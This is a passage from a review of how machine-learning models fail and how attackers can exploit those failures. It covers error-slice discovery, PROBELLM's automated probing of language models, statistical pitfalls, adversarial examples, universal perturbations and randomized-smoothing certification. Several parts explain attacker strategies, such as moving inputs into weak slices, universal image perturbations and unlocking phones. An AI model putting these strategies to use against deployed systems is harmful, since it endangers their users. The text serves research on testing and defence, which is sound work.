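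Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, stay with similarity but measure it differently. They link each input to its nearest neighbours and call a slice compact if its members have many links to one another. Their algorithm gives every input a weight w between 0 and 1, caps the total weight at a chosen share of the data, and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

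where lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours inputs with large errors, the second favours inputs that are linked, and λ sets the balance. Since the method only needs the size of each error, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as locating objects in a picture.

*CB-SLICE*, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), applies to models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use them to predict the class. It finds the concepts that most affect the final answer and groups misclassified examples by their values. One test used a standard set of bird photographs in which land birds usually appear over land and water birds over water. Researchers already knew that models are less accurate on land birds over water, but the model still classified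 about 80% of these correctly, so an attacker who knew only about the background could expect to succeed about one time in five. CB-SLICE traced one group of the failures to birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds.

Each of the three papers compares its method with Domino using precision at 10. This is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the true slice.

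| Groups errors by | Needs | Test | Precision at 10 | Domino on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause (Wang and colleagues) | Model parameters and training data | Rare slices, photographs | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Compactness (Yu and colleagues) | Vectors and the size of each error | Rare slices | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Concept (Konforti and colleagues) | Concept labels and a model built on them | Land and water birds | 0.83 | 0.62 |

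These figures can't be used to rank the new methods, because the set-ups differ, as Domino's own scores suggest. Finding more slices can also mean more false alarms. Wang and colleagues' method found 91% of the weaknesses planted in a synthetic benchmark, compared with 85% for the best earlier method, but about 15% of the weaknesses it reported were false, compared with 7% for the earlier one. An outsider would rarely have the training data needed to group errors by cause, but Domino needs only labelled examples and the model's outputs, so a customer with access to the model could run it.

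### Why a discovered slice can mislead

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from discovered slices in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and picked five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices on which the network often missed the object. Another 20 sets of random misses served as a baseline.

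Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 sets of 20 pictures and, for each set, wrote a hypothesis about what kind of picture the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched for pictures matching each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on pictures of that kind of object in general.

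Only 51% of the hypotheses were correct: 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random misses. The only statistically significant difference was between Domino and the random misses. The students could not have identified the correct hypotheses by how well they fitted the pictures. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' slices. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

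Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people because they are designed to return errors. Suppose a test set has 400 photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model misses 20 of them, a 5% error rate that is no higher than in other weather. An algorithm that groups pictures by similarity and error can put exactly those 20 into one slice, and anyone looking at the slice will conclude that the model does badly in snow. But the model gets the other 380 right, and an attacker who waited for snow would gain nothing. The danger is greatest with methods like CB-SLICE that group only misclassified examples, since their slices have an error rate of 100% however well the model does on similar inputs.

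The remedy is to find every input in the group, including those the model handles correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this for text by having a language model decide whether each item in a dataset fits a description. In its example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags harmless ones about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but the language model can find them. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for vision models, also checks each description. If a description captures a weakness, errors should become more common as inputs fit it more closely, so the method keeps a description only if the rank correlation between fit and error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant.

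### From failure cases to failure modes in language models

Language models can be wrong in many ways on the same question, so researchers also classify how an answer fails. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and 35 datasets, and to sort these mistakes into 17 categories. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by leaving out something the question asked for. These categories can help a developer decide what to fix, but an attacker can't predict from a category such as "computation error" which questions will produce that error.

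In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure case, which is a single wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a set of wrong answers with a common cause. Their system searches for failure modes using a fixed number of test questions. It starts from questions in an existing benchmark. At each step, it either moves to a topic unlike those already covered (a "Macro" step) or varies a question it has already asked, for instance by swapping a name (a "Micro" step). A second language model writes the new question, using web search and Python to help establish the right answer.

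To decide which earlier question v to build on, the system gives each candidate a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of follow-up questions already tried from v, E(v) is the number of those that the model got wrong, and u is the question that v came from. The first term is higher for questions whose follow-ups have often caused errors, and the second is higher for questions from which few follow-ups have been tried. If one question has led to 6 errors in 10 follow-ups and another to 1 error in 2, and N(u) is 12, then with β = 0.5 their scores are 0.85 and 1.06. The search therefore continues from the second question, although a slightly smaller share of its follow-ups caused errors.

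The system then turns each failure into a vector that reflects both the question and what was wrong with the answer, and clusters the vectors. A language model describes each cluster based on some typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help keep the description from being too broad.

Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. The search found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 from the existing benchmarks, and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4. Test questions cost less than ten cents each on average. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could also help people find weaknesses to exploit, and recommend publishing summaries of failure modes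 instead of the most harmful prompts.

The search chose questions because similar ones had failed, so the high error rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. For the five models where Huang and colleagues report this figure, between 32% and 51% of failures were too scattered to fit any cluster. They also define a failure mode as a set of failures only, so it has no error rate. Anyone who wants to exploit or repair a failure mode needs to write new questions that fit its description, count both right and wrong answers, and run each question several times to see how often the failure repeats.

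Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, start from a model's wrong outputs rather than its inputs. They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: writing TypeScript code, writing code in the compiler language MLIR, designing molecules, and summarising conversations without revealing private details. A compiler or similar program checked each output. A larger language model then wrote filters, short programs that recognise a bad output from its opening part, and the researchers kept those that caught failures while rarely rejecting the studied model's good outputs. Each round of learning needed only 50 to 500 sample outputs.

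In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the filters caught between 45% and 99% of the bad outputs. The exception was Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, which made too few mistakes to learn much from. Often a few filters accounted for a large share of the bad outputs caught. For Qwen2.5 7B writing MLIR, 20 filters caught 74% of the bad outputs, and the three most active ones caught 52%. One filter that looked only for three operators that don't exist in the language caught 35%. On TypeScript, though, the same model's top three filters caught 17%.

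Fixing one pattern can expose another. When Kim and colleagues applied their first filters to the smallest Qwen model on TypeScript, one kind of syntax error fell from 260 in 500 outputs to 7, but another kind of error rose from 23 to 51. A repair can therefore make both the attacker's and the defender's lists of weaknesses out of date. These filters also describe the wrong output without identifying the prompts that cause it. That can still be enough for an attacker who can prepare for a particular wrong output, for example by registering a package name that a model tends to invent.

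### How many slices look bad by chance

Anyone who looks at enough groups will find one with a high error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and a slice of 50 inputs contains 10 errors where we would expect 2.5. If the tester chose the slice before looking at the errors, the probability of 10 or more by chance is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σₖ₌₁₀⁵⁰ C(50, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00016

or about one in 6,300. If the tester searched 1,000 slices of this size and reported the worst, the probability that at least one would look this bad by chance could be as high as 1,000 × 0.00016, or about 0.16. This is the Bonferroni bound, which adds up the probabilities for all the slices and holds even when they overlap. To bring it below 0.05, the tester would need to see 11 errors in the slice instead of 10. With a weaker standard of evidence, false findings become almost certain. *Structural Enforcement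 of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the figures for independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive: at least one false positive turns up more than 64% of the time in 20 tests, and more than 99% of the time in 100.

Bonferroni's correction is so strict in large searches that it hides real patterns, so many testers prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that limits this rate by tracking how much error is still permitted. Each test reduces that amount and each finding restores some of it, so the tester doesn't need to know in advance how many slices the search will cover.

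A simpler safeguard is to test on fresh data. If the tester picks one slice and draws 50 new inputs from it, 6 errors are enough to meet the usual 5% significance threshold, because the result no longer needs to be corrected for the number of slices searched. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would produce at least 6 errors about 95% of the time.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often false. If the 50 inputs are 10 documents with five questions each, and the model gets either all or none of a document's questions right, then 10 errors are just two bad documents. At a 5% error rate, the chance of two or more bad documents in 10 is 8.6%, over 500 times the chance given by the first calculation. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate computers, found such bunching in 12 of the 15 models it tested. These models passed every check on a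 task, or failed at least four, more often than they would if the checks failed independently. For top models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the bunching remained on easy and intermediate tasks after a correction for difficulty.

Testers can also estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the data. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 hard tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed on them, and none of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data produced clusters as distinct as the real ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses shuffling to check individual patterns. It compares a model's error rates on questions with and without each of several properties, such as being long. It then shuffles which questions are labelled as having each property, which creates decoy properties unrelated to the errors. If 4 of 200 decoys show a gap in error rates above some threshold,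 we should expect about 0.2 of 10 real properties to do so by chance. If 6 of the 10 do, about 3% of those findings are probably false. A property that passes must also show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on separate questions.

The first test of the procedure used 160 questions about tables of staff and projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions wrong when finding a code from its project took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. The procedure confirmed six error patterns, five of which were versions of this three-lookup failure. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

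But these samples were too small to show much. In simulations of the three audits, the procedure found a true gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and it reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the gap was 36 to 47 points. An attacker could gain a lot from a slice that such an audit would almost certainly miss. The decoys also had no clear advantage over standard methods, one of which, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, picked the same six patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in one of the benchmarks so that no real pattern was left, decoys led to a false report 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

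Attackers don't need to be as careful as testers about false patterns. A tester who reports a false pattern wastes a developer's time and may prompt a harmful fix, while an attacker who tries one wastes only the attempts. If each attempt takes little time and money, the attacker can try every suspicious group of inputs and keep the ones that work.

### What turns a slice into an opening

To exploit a slice, an outsider has to recognise it and be able to move inputs into it. Wang and colleagues' method found a good candidate in a model that sorts news stories by topic. The model had classified 45 business stories as world news, apparently because they mentioned countries. Anyone can see whether a story names a country, and its writer can add one. Someone who wanted a company announcement classified as world news might only need to mention a country, such as Nigeria, in the text.

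The 45 stories don't prove that this would work. Many other business stories may name a country and still end up in the right section. The stories in the slice also share other features with world news, including a senate vote and a threatened strike, and these may have misled the model instead. To find out, a tester could take business stories that the model classifies correctly, add a country to each, and count how many the model then labels as world news. If moving an input into the slice raises the chance of an error from 5% to 20%, and an error is worth G to the attacker, the move is profitable on average when it costs less than 0.15 × G.

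Slices that come from a misleading correlation are often the easiest for an attacker to enter, because the attacker can change the feature that causes the error without changing the thing being classified. A fraudster might paint a chest drain onto an X-ray to make a healthy lung pass for a collapsed one. Slices that come from rare training examples can be harder to enter. An outsider may know that a model does badly on a rare disease but have no way to give a patient that disease. Some of these slices are still easy to enter. For example, a burglar who learns that a camera system fails at night can wait until dark.

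Other slices may offer nothing to exploit because the model is right and the labels are wrong. The news model also classified most of a group of 139 stories as business when they were labeled science and technology. Many were about the profits and products of companies such as Intel and Google, and Wang and colleagues think the labels may be wrong.

### Unequal error rates between groups of people

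Some of the best-known slices are groups of people. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found that commercial face recognition systems were much less accurate on women with darker skin. Konforti and colleagues cite similar gaps in models that diagnose skin disease, which do worse on darker skin because the training data contain too few examples of it. Fairness researchers look for such gaps across many overlapping groups, sometimes using strict standards such as multicalibration, which requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within every group.

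These errors do harm even when no attacker exploits them. A patient whose melanoma goes undetected is worse off, and can't avoid the error by leaving the affected group. Whether an attacker can also benefit depends on the direction of the error. The toxicity filter in Yang and colleagues' example would block harmless comments about Muslims, but it wouldn't help anyone get abuse past it.

Face recognition can reject a phone's owner or accept a stranger. If a phone fails to recognise its owner 1% of the time for most people and 10% of the time for one group, members of that group are locked out ten times as often, which is unfair to them but doesn't help a thief. A phone might instead accept a stranger's face 0.1% of the time for most owners and 1% of the time for owners in that group. A thief who can try 100 different faces, each with an independent chance of success, would then get into most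 owners' phones about 10% of the time, and into phones from that group about 63% of the time. The thief only has to choose whose phone to steal, and doesn't need to belong to the group or use a disguise. People in that group are then both less protected and more likely to be targeted. A single accuracy figure for each group doesn't distinguish these errors, so testers need to measure false rejections and false acceptances separately.

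## From errors under random noise to errors an attacker can reach

An attacker who can't move an input into a different slice may still be able to alter it slightly, for example by changing the pixels of a photograph. The attack's success then depends on the distance from the photograph to the nearest error. That distance is hard to measure because the error may lie in any of thousands of directions. The error rate under random noise is much easier to measure, because a tester can add noise to the photograph a thousand times and count the wrong answers. Ford and colleagues worked out how much a tester can learn about the distance by measuring the error rate.

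### The distance for a linear classifier

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so each is a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and the tester adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each. Ford and colleagues assume that this noise never changes what the photograph shows, so the right answer stays the same.

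A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and the error set is everything on the far side of it, which mathematicians call a half-space. Let d be the distance from the photograph to the boundary. Noise causes an error only if it carries the photograph at least d in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, since movement along the boundary has no effect. The part of the noise that points in any single direction is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ is therefore

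μ = P(σZ ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is less than t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is about σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, but in three dimensions it would be only 0.17 away. Extra dimensions make the noise longer without moving the nearest error, because almost all of the added length is in directions that don't affect whether the model makes an error.

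An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change 1/24 as long as random noise that causes an error in 1% of attempts. Spread evenly over the photograph, that change would alter each pixel value by about 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. To double that distance, to 0.47, a developer would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away.

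### Error sets of any shape

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for an error set of any shape. If a noisy copy falls in the error set with probability μ < 1/2, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when the error set is a half-space.

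The theorem is a relative of the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. Imagine widening the error set by a distance ε on every side. Among all sets that noise hits with the same probability, the half-space gains the least probability from the widening. This gives

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

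These distances are measured from the noisy copies, and the original photograph can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 5.71 of the original and wrong about everything beyond that. About 1% of noisy copies fall outside that radius, and most of the others are within 0.2 of the boundary, so the inequality holds. But an attacker who starts from the original has to move 5.71 to reach an error. The inequality therefore proves that errors lie close to noisy photographs, and only experiments can show whether they also lie close to clean ones. It also doesn't show where the errors are.

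### How closely neural networks follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each photograph, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it gets too far from the original. Most photographs lay close to the line that the linear formula predicts. The network that departed most from that line had been adversarially trained, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

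In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024, where the network mistook the panda for an indri, a kind of lemur. A tester who counts one kind of mistake under noise can therefore badly overestimate how much an attacker must change the image to cause another kind.

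In all five networks compared with the isoperimetric limit, the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error was already close to that limit. Developers therefore could not move errors much further from those copies without also reducing the error rate under noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had helped mainly by reducing that error rate.

Training on noisy images doesn't solve the problem, since networks also have to handle new images. One network trained with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another, trained with σ = 0.1, had an error rate of at least one in 1,000 under that noise on about 40% of test images. If the boundary were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

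Noise tests are also a quick way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, such as compressing or randomly resizing images, that other researchers had already broken with better attacks. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But the check can mislead. Adversarial training made one network for MNIST's handwritten digits resistant to small changes, apparently by teaching it to round each pixel to black or white. Under noise with σ = 0.3, that network was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Rounding makes a network far from linear, so its error rate under noise no longer predicts the distance to its nearest error.

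### Knowing that an error exists and finding it

An attacker who makes random changes has almost no chance of finding the error at a distance of 0.23. A random change of length 0.5 is more than twice as long as necessary, but in 3,072 dimensions only about 1/55 of that length typically points in any one direction. The change therefore moves the photograph only about 0.009 towards the boundary, and its chance of crossing it is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. With heavy noise, the attacker would need only about 100 attempts, but the result would be visibly grainy.

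Someone who knows the weights of a linear classifier can read the right direction from them and needs only one step. With a neural network, the gradient gives the best direction near the current image, and projected gradient descent follows it. An attacker who can only submit queries has to infer the direction from the model's answers, which takes more work. Finding the nearest error for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but an attacker only needs an error that is near enough.

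A tester has the opposite problem, because a failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors nearby. The defences that Ford and colleagues rechecked had made the gradient vanish, so the usual search had no direction to follow. Attackers who searched differently still found the errors.

### One change that works on most images

An attacker has to search less if the result of one search works on more than one photograph. It does for a linear classifier, because the shortest path to the boundary runs in the same direction from every photograph on one side of it. Moving those photographs by 0.5 in that direction makes the classifier mislabel every one that is less than 0.5 from the boundary.

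Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that something similar holds for deep networks. They found single, nearly invisible changes that made a network misclassify most natural images. These changes also worked well on other networks. Formally, a change ρ is universal if its length is at most ξ and

P(f(x + ρ) ≠ f(x)) ≥ δ

for a randomly chosen image x, where f is the classifier and δ is the share of images on which its answer must change. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), changes no longer than 4% of an image's own length fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more. Later researchers found such changes using only a few images, or none at all.

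Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 dollars to find a universal change that works on 80% of photographs. If the attacker applies it to 10,000 photographs, it will work on about 8,000 of them, at a cost of 12.5 cents per success. An attacker who had to search separately for each photograph would pay for 10,000 searches.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the boundaries around different images must be geometrically related. Why would they be, when the images show such different things?

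### Predictive but fragile features

One answer is that the vulnerable directions come from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right answer. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps. An attacker can then reverse the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

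In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust, or fragile.

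To test the idea, they slightly changed photographs from CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network gave a particular wrong answer for each one, then relabelled each photograph with that answer. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to any person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When the wrong labels were picked at random, the new network was right on 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the changes exploited only quirks of the first network. In a stricter version, every class got one fixed wrong label, so everything a person could see consistently matched the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a reduced version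 of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly accurate and somewhat resistant to attacks, although it had never seen an attacked image. The training data must therefore be part of the cause of the vulnerability.

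Other researchers questioned how much these experiments prove. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that with random labels, the small changes can also carry traces of robust features, which could account for some of the 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-label version to rule this out, because its robust features point to the wrong class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it too learned to classify ordinary images. Wallace therefore sees the original result as a case of one network learning from another's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say that those errors pass on useful features, as the altered images do.

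Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced attacks that didn't use shared features. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. The changed images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels classified 2.5% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on ordinary attacks.

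Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each image was all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of only 0.01. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem predicts this kind of harm from memorised labels.

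Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's bugs would not remove the ones that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both kinds and uses "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots in one set of weights. An attacker can prepare an attack on a fragile feature using a different network, and it will often survive retraining. An attack on a bug usually requires access to the exact network and stops working when the owner trains a new one.

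Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are features in the full sense, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

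### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent features. They appear to represent each one as a direction in the space of their neurons' activity. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it may have to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using 512 numbers.

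Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own strength, the sum runs over all other features i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how far the two directions overlap. An ordinary photograph activates few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many together. Suppose 400 unrelated features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Raising each by 0.02 is a change of total length 0.4, but it moves the reading of the target by 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8. That is twice as much as the attacker would get from a change of the same length aimed at the target alone. To a person, the combined change would look like noise, because the 400 features have nothing to do with one another.

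Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. The rarer each feature was in the training data, the more features the networks packed in, and the easier they generally became to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a network of that kind. Adversarially trained versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition. They consider that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though their experiments support only the weaker claim that it is one cause.

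In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for attacks on a simple linear network. It uses the directions that represent two classes in the network to predict the best input change for turning one class into the other. They then searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, which had no access to the formula. The cosine similarity between the predicted attacks and those found by the search was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Attacks on vision transformers, a more realistic kind of image classifier, also showed the predicted structure after the researchers added a narrow layer to force features to share neurons.

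This match can't establish on its own that superposition causes the vulnerability, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The formula for the best change follows from the network's weights and would hold for any linear network, including one whose features don't overlap. The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that their account complements the one based on fragile features.

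The two accounts can both be true, since one describes the data and the other describes how a network stores what it learned. Both predict that making a network more robust will make it less accurate, either because it gives up useful patterns or because it has room for fewer features. In both, attack directions come from what the network has learned, so an attacker can expect them to recur across images.

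### Turning a noise test into a guarantee

If noise can reveal that an error is near, it can also help to prove that none is. In randomised smoothing, the smoothed classifier returns whichever answer the original classifier gives most often on noisy copies of the photograph. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an attacker must move the photograph before this answer can change. If the most common answer has a probability p above one half, the safe distance is

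R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, R is 0.23, the same as before, because the two results describe the same worst case. Suppose we know only that 99% of noisy copies of the photograph get the answer "cat". An attacker who shifts the photograph shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. Among the classifiers consistent with that 99%, the share of "cat" answers falls fastest for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length s, its share is Φ(2.33 − s/σ), which is 91% at s = 0.1, 63% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.23. The share for any other classifier is at least as high, so the majority answer can't change for a shift shorter than 0.23.

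The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still make an error at a distance of 0.01, but an attacker who finds that error changes only a few of the votes. The formula works for any original classifier, however large, and nobody can prove a longer safe distance from p alone.

In practice, the owner has to estimate p from a sample. If 990 out of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the owner can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 97.6%, which reduces the safe distance from 0.23 to 0.20. Guaranteeing a large distance requires a very large sample. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the owner can guarantee no more than 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

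Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each guarantee, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time. Answering without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, though the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the classifier decline much more often by altering photographs so that the vote is nearly tied.

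More noise extends the safe distance but makes photographs harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of photographs, and on 49% it was both right and provably safe up to a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was both right and provably safe up to a distance of 3.0. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

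Developers have since reduced this drawback by cleaning up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, followed by an off-the-shelf classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that at larger distances, the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier on such images raised provably safe accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a distance of 1.25.

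*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times faster. For changes to an image's pixel values that add up to at most 0.5, it reports 86.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But the calculation treats the network as linear near each image, so its certificates depend on how good that approximation is, while Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rely on it.

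### Robust image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most robust classifiers have no proof of robustness, so researchers judge them by how well they withstand strong attacks. The main leaderboard, RobustBench, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. In the most common test, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

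*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Largest change to each number | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that attacks overturn | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
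| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% | 91.0% |

An attacker who knows everything about the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard can therefore still turn about one in five of its correct answers into errors with a change that few people would notice. The protection also makes the model less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of the accuracy gap arises because robust models use older or smaller designs, but robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what developers can now achieve.

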